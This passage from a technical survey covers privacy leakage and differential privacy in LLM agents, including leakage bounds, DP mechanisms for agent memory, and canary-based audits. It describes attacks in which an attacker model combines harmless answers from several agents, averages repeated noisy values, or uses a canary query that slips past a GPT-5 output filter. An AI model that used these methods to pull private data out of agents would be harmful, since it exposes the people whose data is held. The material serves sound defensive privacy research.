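I(X;Y₁,…,Yₙ) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁) + … + I(X;Yₙ|Y₁,…,Yₙ₋₁).

Each term is the average new information in one observation for someone who has already seen the earlier ones. The total cannot exceed H(X), the entropy of the secret, because an observer can learn at most the whole secret. For example, if an agent's greeting always depends on whether a PIN is odd or even, it leaks 1 bit in the first message and nothing in the later ones.

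A noisy leak behaves differently. Take the agent whose sign-off correctly indicates a diagnosis two times out of three, and suppose that it makes a fresh random choice for every email. Half of the patients have the diagnosis, so the secret holds 1 bit. Someone who collects the emails about one patient can count the sign-offs and go with the majority:

| Emails seen | Chance of guessing the diagnosis | Bits leaked in total | Bits per email × number of emails |
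|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 79% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.84 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 8.17 |

A leak of 0.08 bits per email is small, but 25 emails are enough to make the diagnosis almost certain. Multiplying the leak per email by the number of emails gives a safe upper limit on the total leak here, but that limit soon exceeds 1 bit, the most anyone could learn about the diagnosis.

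Taylor and colleagues prove that leakage of this kind approaches its maximum exponentially fast, whether it is measured by mutual information, min-entropy leakage, maximal leakage or gain functions. The speed depends on the two secrets that are hardest to tell apart. For secrets x and x′, it is given by the Chernoff information

C = −log₂ min_s Σ_y p(y|x)^s p(y|x′)^(1−s),

where s ranges from 0 to 1. For the sign-offs C is 0.085 bits, which means that in the long run the chance of a wrong guess halves about every 12 emails.

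The theorem applies when every observation comes from the same channel, the adversary knows that channel, and the observations are independent once the secret is fixed. Fresh sessions that start from the same context and request come close to meeting these conditions, because the model generates each reply separately. Independence fails when an assistant rereads its own old messages, because they can affect what it writes next. If the sign-off agent chose a sign-off once and saved it in a template, every later email would repeat it, and the total leakage would stay at 0.08 bits.

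For the leak to become complete, each secret must also produce different output probabilities from the others. When the greeting depends only on whether the PIN is odd or even, 5,000 PINs remain possible after any number of messages. The theorem concerns averages, so an individual observer can become less certain after another message. A reader who sees "Kind regards" and then "Best wishes", for example, is back at even odds.

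### Harmless answers that combine

The total can exceed the sum of the separate leaks when the observations are not independent given the secret. Suppose a shop has eight customers with randomly assigned numbers, and four of them, also chosen at random, have bought a heart monitor. One agent reveals which customer numbers bought a monitor, and another reveals the number of a customer named John. Either answer alone leaves the chance that John bought a monitor at 50%, so each leaks 0 bits about whether he did. Together they reveal whether he did, which leaks 1 bit. In the chain rule, the whole bit is in the second term, I(X;Y₂|Y₁).

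In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which no agent can infer the sensitive fact alone. Each agent holds a harmless table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or one linking customer numbers to purchases. Qwen3-32B plays the attacker and receives a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask them. The test therefore measures what the answers reveal to an attacker who already knows the right questions. A real attacker would first have to work those out.

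When the agents were told only to reason step by step, the attacker failed completely in 31% of sensitive scenarios against Qwen3-32B, 34% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% against GPT-5, all models from 2025. Giving each agent a list of sensitive combinations and a log of the questions it had received raised GPT-5's figure to 92%, but the other two stayed below 40%. The most balanced defense let the agents pool their logs and gave each of them a veto. The attacker then failed in 87% to 90% of cases, and the agents still answered harmless questions of the same kind at least as often as before. Pooling makes sense because the leak comes from combining several agents' answers, and no agent can see that combination from its own log.

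Adding agents also adds recipients. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios without an attacker and varied how the agents were connected. Their overall leakage measure varied only between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to the extra agents in larger arrangements rose to as much as 52.2%, from a two-agent baseline that is 0% by definition because it has no extra agents. A count of how often secrets appear would miss this change because it doesn't include who received them.

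### Does leakage multiply along a chain of agents?

In a pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, suppose that agent i has its own secret Sᵢ and that its output Oᵢ leaks at most εᵢ bits about that secret. (This ε limits mutual information and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) They assume that the secrets are independent and that later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the messages passed along. For N agents they prove that

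I(O_N;S₁,…,S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(N−i) εᵢ.

If five agents in a chain leak at most 0.1 bits each, the upper limit for the chain is 3.1 bits, and the first agent accounts for 1.6 of them. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage is amplified along the chain. But an upper limit does not show that leakage ever gets that high, and in many cases a smaller upper limit holds.

If the agents' other inputs are independent of one another and of the secrets, the chain rule splits the final leakage into two parts. The part about the last agent's own secret is at most ε_N. The part about all earlier secrets cannot exceed what the previous agent's output revealed about them, by the data-processing property. Applying the same step to each earlier agent gives

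I(O_N;S₁,…,S_N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N,

or 0.5 bits in the example.

The experiments fit the plain sum better than the doubling. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri built pipelines of two to five small open models. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and medical questions, their average estimate of mutual information rose roughly linearly, from 0.49 for two agents to 0.70 for three, 0.90 for four and 1.05 for five. That is a 2.1-fold increase from two agents to five, while the plain sum grows 2.5-fold and the doubling limit 10-fold. The estimates are weak evidence about the exact shape of the growth because they come from MINE, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Longer pipelines also did worse on a more direct measure, with the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed falling from 42% to 21%.

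Neither limit covers agents that share an input. Suppose the first agent scrambles its secret with a random key, and the last agent unscrambles it with the same key. Checking the first agent's output alone would show a leak of 0 bits, yet the final output contains the whole secret. Agents that work for the same owner often share documents and memory, so testing each one separately is not enough.

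### Runs, periods and people

A leak rate of 1% per run can affect a few owners or most of them. Suppose 1,000 owners each use an agent 100 times a year. If all the leaks come from ten owners whose mailboxes cause the same leak every time, 1% of owners are affected. If the leaks occur at random, 63% of owners are affected at least once. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run each scenario several times and report both the leak rate per run and the share of scenarios that leak at least once.

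*HEAMS* (2026) evaluated memory systems for agents. An agent with all its memories in the context window leaked 50.8% of the fields it should have withheld, and leaked at least one of them on 69.0% of the tasks. An owner's risk over a year also depends on how many tasks the agent does and how often they involve the same fields.

A useful report would give the number of runs, the period they represent, and whether the rate counts fields, tasks or people. It should also state who could see the outputs, since someone who reads a hundred emails can infer a diagnosis that a hundred strangers reading one each would not. Differential privacy accounts for accumulated leakage in its guarantee, and *DP-MemView* (2026) applies it to an agent's memory so that one limit covers the whole transcript.

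## Differential privacy and the accounting of a budget

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of anything an observer might see. The limit comes from a proof about the randomness in the system, so it covers outputs that testers never collected. Attack experiments can show that a claimed limit is wrong but can't prove that it holds.

### The definition and its variants

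A procedure M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighboring datasets differ in one person's data. With δ = 0, the probability of any output on one dataset can be at most 1.1 times its probability on a neighboring dataset for ε = 0.1, 2.7 times for ε = 1 and about 22,000 times for ε = 10. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that answer questions from private documents and finds that some define neighbors by adding or removing a record and others by replacing one. Replacing a record means removing it and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes 2ε for replacing one.

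Such a guarantee usually comes from adding noise. Adding or removing one patient changes the number of patients with diabetes by at most 1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough for the guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the answer is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a hospital with 4,000 diabetic patients but makes the count useless for a practice with six.

A personal assistant has only one owner, so it needs the local version of the definition, in which any two possible values of the secret are neighbors. The agent whose sign-off correctly indicates a diagnosis two times out of three has ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with δ = 0, because the diagnosis changes the probability of each sign-off by at most a factor of two. The agent that tosses a coin to choose its sign-off has ε = 0. The agent that always follows the rule has no finite ε, because one of its sign-offs is impossible for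 a patient with the diagnosis.

The δ allows for outputs whose probability ratio exceeds the limit set by ε. The agent that writes out a 32-bit code in one run out of eight needs a δ of 1/8, however large its ε. Even a small δ can permit a bad design. A system that holds passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000, because changing one user's password changes the output only if the system picks that user. Yet every run gives away somebody's password. Designers therefore want δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

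The local version is a strict requirement when the recipient needs a roughly accurate number. To make a weight of 50 kg nearly indistinguishable from one of 120 kg, an agent would have to add so much noise that the number would be useless. The metric version replaces the limit e^ε with e^(ε × d), where d is the distance between two values, so it hides small differences but lets large ones show.

### Adding up the cost

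Anything computed from an output, without looking at the private data again, has the same ε and δ as the output. This rule, called post-processing, is the counterpart of the data-processing property for bits. An agent can therefore reuse a private output without using more of the privacy budget, but every new look at the raw data uses more of it.

Basic composition adds up these costs. If k releases from the same data each satisfy (ε, δ), together they satisfy (kε, kδ), even when each request depends on earlier answers. Advanced composition often gives a lower total ε in exchange for a slightly larger δ. The total ε is

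ε × √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

and the total δ is kδ + δ′, where the designer chooses δ′. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 4.8 and 1.05, which makes 5.9 instead of 10.

Each email's sign-off multiplies or divides a reader's odds on the diagnosis by two, and over many emails these steps partly cancel. Adding the ε values covers the case where every step goes the same way. Advanced composition gives a smaller total ε because it counts such extreme runs as part of the δ.

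| Releases | ε of each | Total ε by addition | Total ε by advanced composition (δ′ = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 25.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 220 |

Both totals are valid, so a designer can use the smaller one. Addition gives the smaller total when there are few releases or when each has a large ε, and Zhang notes that the advanced formula never helps once ε reaches ln 2. For 100 answers at ε = 2, even the best possible general rule only lowers the total from 200 to 199.6. The document systems in the survey that report a budget per answer use values between 1 and 40, so for most of them the total is the sum of the per-answer budgets.

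The advanced formula also assumes that the number of releases and the ε of each are fixed in advance. Nobody can fix these for an agent whose next request depends on the last reply. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two ways to keep the account valid. A privacy filter halts the process before any release that would push the running totals of ε and δ past a preset limit. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and gives a valid running total at any moment.

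*DDUO* (2021) describes a tool for analyzing the privacy of programs while they run. According to the paper, when privacy losses add up by basic composition, choosing them during the run instead of in advance does not worsen the bound on the total. With advanced composition, the bound has slightly worse constants if the losses are chosen during the run.

The account itself can leak private information if the amounts deducted depend on private data. If an assistant used up its budget faster whenever it found a medical record, when it stopped giving personal answers would reveal that the record existed. An account that others can observe must therefore depend only on the requests and on what the agent has already released.

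### From ε to bits

There is a simple link between ε and leakage in bits. Suppose the guarantee holds with δ = 0 between any two values of the secret. In the channel table, the largest entry in the column for an observation y is then at most e^ε times any other entry in that column. It is therefore also at most e^ε times their average under any prior, which is p(y). Adding up over all observations gives

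Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x) ≤ e^ε.

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the maximal leakage, so the system leaks at most ε × log₂ e = 1.44ε bits. The limit holds for min-entropy leakage and for every prior and gain function. At ε = 1, the limit is 1.44 bits, so seeing the output can multiply the chance of guessing the secret by at most 2.7.

For the sign-off agent the limit is 1 bit, although its maximal leakage is only 0.42 bits. A sharper version of the argument gives the exact figure here. With m equally likely secrets, the chance of guessing right in one try is at most

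e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1).

For two possible diagnoses and ε = ln 2, this is 2/3, as expected. For a four-digit PIN, it is 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1 but 69% at ε = 10. An agent could therefore satisfy differential privacy with ε = 10 and still reveal the PIN more than half the time.

If δ is above zero, ε no longer limits the leakage in bits. The agent that writes out its code in one run out of eight has ε = 0 and δ = 1/8, but leaks 29 bits. A low leakage in bits also doesn't imply a low ε. An agent that states a patient's diagnosis in one run out of 1,000, and otherwise reveals nothing, has a maximal leakage of 0.0014 bits, but no finite ε covers it when δ is zero.

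For a database of many people, the guarantee usually holds only between databases that differ in one person's record. Two databases of 1,000 patients can differ in all 1,000 records, and each differing record adds ε to the bound. At ε = 1, the limit on leakage about the whole database is therefore 1,440 bits.

The limit of 1.44 bits still applies to one patient's record if that record is statistically independent of the others. If a hereditary disease runs in a family of four, an observer may learn about one member from the records of all four, and the limit rises to 5.8 bits. Differential privacy also permits conclusions that don't depend on whether a particular person's record is included. If an agent truthfully reports that nine out of ten people in a certain job have hearing loss, anyone can infer that a worker in that job probably has it, even if the agent never held that worker's record.

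### Where an agent could add the randomness

A language model already picks its words at random, so one might hope that an agent is differentially private as it stands. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, work out when this would be true. Before each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and it turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a setting called the temperature, T. Suppose that changing one record can change each score by at most Δ. Then each token costs at most 2Δ/T, and a message of L tokens costs

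ε ≤ 2ΔL/T.

With Δ = 0.1 and T = 1, the bound for a 100-token message is 20, which allows a probability ratio of up to 485 million. Doubling the temperature halves the bound but makes the text more erratic, and the bound grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. The main difficulty is that Yang and Zhu assume Δ rather than measure it. When an agent reads a patient's name in a record, the score for that name can jump by far more than 0.1. A designer would have to enforce the limit on Δ for the bound to hold, so the formula gives no guarantee for an ordinary agent.

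Some systems do enforce a limit, by using private examples to vote on labels. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one called PromptPATE, which divides the private examples among many prompts. The model labels the same public text with each prompt, and each label counts as a vote. The system adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning label. An example that appears in one prompt can change only one vote, so a moderate amount of noise hides its effect. The labeled public texts then become the examples in the agent's working prompt. Because of the post-processing property, reusing them doesn't consume any more of the privacy budget. A related method generates synthetic examples in a single private pass.

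Voting also works for longer answers. In DPSparseVoteRAG, one of the systems in Zhang's survey, groups of retrieved documents vote on each token of the reply. A noisy test checks whether the groups agree with the token the model would have written without any documents, and the system uses privacy budget on a private vote only if they don't. But it mostly needed an ε of at least 10 per answer to do better than a model without documents.

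Voting favors facts that many records share. A clinic's agent could use it to say which treatment usually helps, because one patient's record makes little difference to that answer. An assistant can't use it to look up its owner's dentist appointment, because an entry in one person's calendar gets a single vote, which the noise is meant to hide.

Systems that answer many questions also differ in when they use the budget. DP-SynRAG generates a collection of artificial documents once, at ε = 10, and can then answer any number of questions from them without using more of the budget, but it can't recover any detail missing from those documents. MURAG keeps the real documents but gives each one its own budget and stops using a document when that budget runs out. Zhang calculates that if a document can serve only one query and each query has a 1% chance of using it, the document has an even chance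 of being used up after about 70 queries, or after fewer than three if the chance is 25%.

*DP-MemView* adapts the idea to an assistant's memory. A trusted program reads the memories and sends the language model only a "view", such as an instruction to give advice that suits someone watching their blood sugar. The views come from a fixed public menu. The program gives each view v a score u(v) between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the owner, and picks it with probability proportional to

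exp(ε × u(v) / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that changing the protected memories can change a score. This rule is called the exponential mechanism. Each protected attribute, such as diabetes or debt, has its own account with a fixed cap. When the cap is reached, the program sends a generic view that doesn't depend on the memories.

In the main tests, an app sent 16 requests under a cap of 2, which was divided into three equal charges. A cap of 2 means that the whole conversation can multiply or divide an observer's odds by at most 7.4, so a 10% suspicion of diabetes could rise to 45% at most. With the private views, a trained classifier fell far short of that limit when it tried to tell users with an attribute from otherwise identical users without it. Its AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 with the private views and 0.84 when the model saw the raw memories. On a scale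 from 0 to 1, replies scored 0.51 for containing the personalization that users needed, compared with 0.52 with raw memories and 0.43 with the generic view alone.

But with such a small budget, the choice of view is close to random. If two views score 1 and 0, and Δ is 1, the program picks the better one only 58% of the time. So users without an attribute received advice meant for people who have it more often than with the generic view (0.12 compared with 0.04).

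Privacy loss is easy to miscount because one memory can reveal several attributes. When *DP-MemView* counted each read against only one attribute, the recorded total was 2, although the actual privacy loss was 4.

An agent that improves itself has further costs to count. In an example that Lin and colleagues work through, an assistant uses private history to revise its own instructions and then reads its memory to book an appointment. It makes K private calls to draft new instructions, each costing (ε₀, δ₀), then spends ε_v on choosing the best draft, and its memory reads have a cap of B. If the same private fact can affect all of these steps, the total is

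(Kε₀ + ε_v + B, Kδ₀).

Twenty calls at 0.1 each, 0.5 for the choice and a cap of 2 add up to a total ε of 4.5. Retries and rejected drafts also count toward the total, since the assistant consulted the private history to produce them.

### RootGuard: adding the noise only once

If an agent adds fresh noise each time it sends a private number, anyone who receives the number repeatedly can average the noise away. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called RootGuard that prevents this by adding noise to each private value once, at the start, and storing the result. The agent sends the stored copy whenever a service requests the value, and uses the stored copies to compute anything that depends on private values, such as a body-mass index. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, later responses reveal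 nothing about the private values beyond what the stored copies already reveal, even if an attacker has taken over the service and chooses the requests.

The same paper shows that adding fresh noise to a derived value can be worse than repeating the original. Suppose a value x lies between 1 and 100, and the agent sends a noisy copy of 1/x. When x is near 1, a small change in x moves 1/x across a large part of its own range, so noise that would hide the change in x doesn't hide the change in 1/x. In this example, the effective ε can be about 100 times the nominal ε.

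Anshumaan and colleagues tested RootGuard with health data from a US government survey and eight medical formulas, such as a liver score that combines age with three blood values. They divided each measurement's range into 1,000 values and used the metric version of differential privacy, with ε = 0.1 per step. Two values ten steps apart, which for triglycerides is about 27 mg/dL, are therefore protected at ε = 1. The lowest and highest values are 999 steps apart, so the guarantee gives practically no protection against telling them apart. The 1.44ε limit is useless at that distance, but for one noisy copy the formula for maximal leakage gives 4.7 of the 10 bits in a value.

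In the reconstruction test, an adversary who knew the noise distribution repeatedly asked for the same value and computed the most likely original. The table shows the average error of these reconstructions as a percentage of the typical value. A higher error means better privacy.

| Requests for the value | Fresh noise each time | Noise added once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
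| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

The two columns already differ after one request because the service receives the value once more when it computes the diagnosis. The error with fresh noise falls roughly with the square root of the number of copies, as it does for any average. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 21.8% to 6.2%, which doesn't match its results section, though the loss of privacy is similar in both. When the adversary spread the requests over all the values and knew the population averages, the error fell from 10.2% to 3.2%.

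RootGuard also gave more accurate medical results. The average error in the computed scores was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise. It put 7.0% of patients in the wrong risk class instead of 15.7%, where being off by one of the three classes counted as half an error. Both methods had the same total budget, but fresh noise used much of it on repeated requests that didn't help the diagnosis, while RootGuard used it all on the stored values. Dividing the budget equally among the stored values reduced the error to 11.4%, and giving a larger share to those with the most effect on the formula reduced it to 7.8%.

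These accuracy figures come from a different setting than the table. To reach 7.8% error, RootGuard used on average more than twice as much ε per value as in the reconstruction test, so an adversary would also have recovered the values more accurately than the table shows. With a budget closer to the one in that test, the error in the scores was 13.6%, against 20.5% for fresh noise, which is a smaller but still clear improvement.

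The results held up when a language model acted as the user's agent. In 21,600 sessions with GPT-5.4 nano, the error at the larger budget was 7.6% for RootGuard and 22.2% for fresh noise. The test software could read every reply the model produced.

The paper's main theorem adds little. It bounds the adversary's advantage by a sum in which each term for a numeric value is at least 1, and an advantage can't exceed 1. The guarantee follows from post-processing without the theorem.

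A more serious limitation is that Anshumaan and colleagues assume the agent correctly identifies every sensitive value. If it overlooks a glucose reading in a doctor's letter and quotes the letter, the service gets the exact number despite the noise on the stored copy. The tests also cover only structured numbers in sessions with one user. A blood test next month would count as a new value and get new noise, so if the patient's health hadn't changed, the service could begin averaging again.

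### What a budget cannot settle

Some tasks require an exact answer that depends on the secret. In the booking example from Lin and colleagues, an owner may have a private reason to avoid evening appointments. If the assistant never books evenings for owners who have such a reason, the definition limits the probability that it books one for any other owner to δ, which is normally close to zero. If the assistant reliably books evenings for everyone else, δ has to be 1 and the guarantee gives no protection.

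Randomizing the choice doesn't help much. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an assistant that gives unrestricted owners an evening appointment 30% of the time must also give one to restricted owners at least 11% of the time. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having the assistant choose only between the two daytime slots for all owners. This keeps the reason private, but unrestricted owners lose the evening slot.

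Agents that cite their sources have the same problem. If an agent always shows the document it used, that document appears with probability 1 when it is in the collection and 0 when it isn't. As Zhang points out, δ must then be 1, however much noise the agent adds to its answer.

Someone also has to choose what the guarantee protects. The systems in Zhang's survey protect single documents, but a patient can have many. For a patient with 20 records, a document-level ε of 10 guarantees only an ε of 200. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the general limit on δ exceeds 1 for a patient with just two records, so it guarantees nothing. In *DP-MemView*, a policy lists the memories that could reveal each attribute, and the attribute's cap doesn't cover any memory the policy overlooks.

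Protecting more data at once makes an agent less useful. Lin and colleagues trained a simple preference model on invented user profiles with ε = 16. The model's accuracy was 79% when the privacy guarantee covered one of a user's choices and 57% when it covered 16 of them. Guessing would score 50%. If the guarantee covered the owner's whole history, a personal assistant would have to behave almost the same as it would for a different owner.

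Finally, ε doesn't measure whether a disclosure was appropriate. Sending a pharmacist the exact prescription is appropriate, even though the agent has no finite ε. An agent that sends a hiring manager a noisy summary of a background check may have a small ε, even though the manager should have received nothing.

Supporters of differential privacy have answers to some of these objections. Lahjouji and Colaco leave the question of appropriateness to contextual integrity, which they treat as a separate foundation. They also point to two variants, Pufferfish and Blowfish, that let a designer tailor the guarantee to what a deployment needs to protect. Pufferfish can cover a fact whose traces are scattered over a long history, but the designer has to specify how the parts of that history are related. Lin and colleagues also note that its privacy losses can simply be added together only under further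 conditions.

Utility-first budgeting addresses the complaint that noise ruins answers, and Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it for consequential decisions. The user states how accurate the answer must be, and the system uses as little of the privacy budget as it can to reach that accuracy. The user gets a usable answer, but ε is not guaranteed to be small.

The main argument for differential privacy is that, for any information that can tolerate noise, it limits what an observer can work out over time, whatever the observer already knows or asks next. The alternatives don't provide such a limit. In the tests of *DP-MemView*, a filter that deleted sensitive text from finished replies still left the classifier with an AUC of 0.79. Masking the protected memories before the model saw them reduced the AUC to 0.5 but also removed much of the personalization.

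## Turning attack results into a lower bound on ε

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on ε, and a privacy audit gives a lower bound. The auditor attacks the system, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that success rate. If this value is higher than the designer's claimed ε, the claim is false.

### From guesses to ε

The auditor plants a canary, an artificial secret that is easy to recognize, in some runs and leaves it out of the others. After each run, an attacker who sees only the observation guesses whether the canary was there. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker says "present". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without it in which the attacker says the same. The outputs that make the attacker say "present" form a set, so the definition of differential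 privacy applies to them directly and requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, which gives a mirror image for runs in which the attacker says "absent":

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)).

The auditor computes both and keeps the larger. The mirror-image formula matters for agents that avoid their secret, as the models that Fairoze and colleagues tested did. Suppose an agent lists 100 random four-digit numbers but never writes the PIN it is protecting. Without that PIN in its context, it would write the same number in about 1% of lists. An attacker who says "absent" whenever the number appears is right every time it appears. The first formula gives only 0.01 for this attack, because the number is usually missing whether or not the agent has the PIN. With δ = 0, the bound from the mirror-image formula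 grows without limit as the auditor adds runs, and 10,000 runs with the PIN and 10,000 without it are enough to show an ε of at least 3.1.

Measured rates vary by chance, so the auditor puts confidence limits into the formulas, as *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes. In the first formula, the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR replace the measured rates. The agent whose sign-off correctly indicates a diagnosis two times out of three has a true ε of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which the formula would give without confidence limits if the measured rates were exactly 2/3 and 1/3. But if an auditor runs the agent 100 times each way and counts 67 true positives and 33 false positives, the audit supports only ε ≥ 0.28 with 95% confidence. With 10,000 runs each way, the bound rises to 0.65.

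### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Suppose an agent always prints its canary, so the attacker never makes a mistake. The agent has no finite ε, yet the audit will report a modest one. After n runs without a false positive, the true FPR could still be as high as 3/n, by the same rule that limits what zero leaks can show. Even with a TPR of 1, the audit therefore can't show more than about ln(n/3):

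| Runs without the canary, none a false positive | Highest ε the audit can show |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7 |

These figures treat the TPR as known. If the auditor also has to estimate it, and splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two rates, the ceilings fall to 5.6 for 1,000 runs and 7.9 for 10,000. Showing an ε of 16 this way would take about 27 million runs.

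When an audited ε is close to the ceiling, the true ε could therefore be much higher. For example, if an audit of 1,000 runs reports 5.6, the true ε could be 6, or the system could have no privacy protection at all.

### What a 1% leak rate means for δ

When the canary is a random number, the auditor can avoid this ceiling, because arithmetic gives the false positive rate. Suppose an agent repeats a random nine-digit canary word for word in 1% of its runs. If the canary had not been there, a nine-digit number in the output would have matched it by chance one time in a billion. Differential privacy then requires

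0.01 ≤ e^ε × 10⁻⁹ + δ.

At ε = 1 the first term on the right is negligible, and even at ε = 10 it is only 0.00002, so δ must be at least about 0.01 for any moderate ε. If δ is zero, ε must be at least 16.1, which allows the canary to make an output 10 million times more likely.

This agent's leak rate of 1% is a large failure of differential privacy, because it is 1,000 times higher than 10⁻⁵, a common choice for δ. Even a single confirmed leak is strong evidence. One verbatim match in 1,000 runs puts the leak rate above 0.005% with 95% confidence, so with δ = 0 the true ε is at least 10.8.

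Differential privacy is supposed to hold for every possible dataset, including adversarial ones, so a violation counts even if the test tasks are unrepresentative. In the AgentCIScope tasks, agents leaked 29.4% of the social security numbers on average. If the numbers were random, δ was about 0.29.

Runs without a leak are much weaker evidence that an agent protects private information than leaks are that it doesn't. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a leak to support a δ of 10⁻⁵, and the result would cover only verbatim copies of the kind of canary tested, in the same kind of task.

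### Two audits of private examples in prompts

Most audits of differential privacy for language models examine the training process, but two sets of experiments audit systems that hold private data in the prompt, as an agent does. These systems show a model private examples of a task, such as labeled customer messages, so it can handle new ones. Like PromptPATE, they divide the examples among several prompts and add noise to the combined answers.

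In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) divided 20 examples among ten prompts. (An unrelated 2026 attack paper has the same name.) In a randomly chosen half of the runs, they replaced one example with a canary, which was a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, a string of rare words, or a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west". The attacker asked about the canary, then examined the noisy vote counts or, for longer texts, the noisy average of the answers.

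Across four datasets and three large models, the audited ε was between 0.54 and 0.87 when the claimed ε was 1, and between 1.95 and 2.16 when it was 8. Choi and colleagues take the gap at high ε as a sign that the theoretical guarantees are too pessimistic. But they set the attacker's threshold so that the FPR was always 0.1, so the audited ε, ln(TPR/0.1), couldn't exceed 2.3. If a vote had exactly the Gaussian noise that ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require, even a perfect attacker would detect only about 65% of the canaries at that FPR, which gives an audited ε of 1.9. The attack therefore seems to have been about as good as it could be, and the threshold explains the low figures.

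Their formula also leaves out δ and the confidence limits. They usually made 100 runs, about 50 with the canary and 50 without. With so few runs, adding confidence limits would reduce an audited ε of 2.1 to about 1.1, and the results for a claimed ε of 1 to zero. The audited values are therefore not lower bounds, but they rise steadily with the claimed ones, so they are useful for ranking settings of the same system.

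The same canaries also exposed a weakness in defenses that add no noise. In one such defense, GPT-5 read each answer and blocked it if it contained private examples. This stopped an ordinary prompt injection that asked for all the examples, but not the canary attack. That attack only needed the model to answer 1 if the canary was present and 0 if not, so the answers contained no private examples for GPT-5 to detect.

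Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *SnapAudit*, found a way to get enough trials with less computation. At temperature zero, a language model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost all the randomness in these systems comes from the noise. They collected the model's answers before any noise was added, 10,000 times for systems with Gaussian noise and 50,000 times for the others, then ran the noise step separately. For the Gaussian systems, they simulated 400,000 noisy outputs. They reused the same model answers for every ε they tested.

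The main audits covered four systems and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table shows the results for an attacker who sees the noisy intermediate values, with δ = 10⁻⁵ where the system uses one:

| Claimed ε | Vote on labels, Gaussian noise | Average of answers, Gaussian noise | Sum of label scores, other noise | Count of keywords, other noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
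| 4 | 3.95 | 2.84 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 7.92 | 5.65 | 6.75 | 6.73 |
| 16 | 15.84 | 11.10 | 8.30 | 8.32 |

The last two columns stop near 8.3 because the audits used too few trials to support a higher bound. With the confidence limits that Xia and colleagues use, 50,000 trials without a false positive give a lower bound of at most about 8.6. For a claimed ε of 16, the true value could be anywhere between 8.3 and 16.

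The values in the first two columns are higher because the auditors assumed that the noise is Gaussian. They measured the attacker's error rates at an ordinary threshold, then used the Gaussian curve to calculate how much an extremely rare output would reveal. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the general formula gives ε ≥ 2.2, but the Gaussian method gives about 13.6. If the noise came from some other distribution, the higher figure could be badly wrong. The assumption is safe here because the auditors could read the code.

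### The flaws that SnapAudit found

The audits by Xia and colleagues uncovered two design flaws in published systems. One was in the vote on labels, which set the amount of Gaussian noise with a textbook formula that is only valid for small ε. At a claimed ε of 16, the audited ε was 17.3 for an attacker who saw only the winning label. The exact formula for Gaussian noise shows that the system added about 12% too little and that its true ε was about 18.9, so the audit detected the flaw but underestimated its size. At a claimed ε of 8, the audited value was 7.9, so the audit did not detect the flaw. The results in the table come from a corrected version.

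The other flaw was in the system that averages answers. It represents each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, scaled to length 1. Two such vectors are 2 apart when they point in opposite directions, so replacing one private example can move the average over T prompts by up to 2/T. The designers assumed a maximum of 1, which is large enough for two or more prompts. With a single prompt, the system adds only half the noise it needs, and the audited ε was 13.0 for a claimed 8 and 25.2 for a claimed 16.

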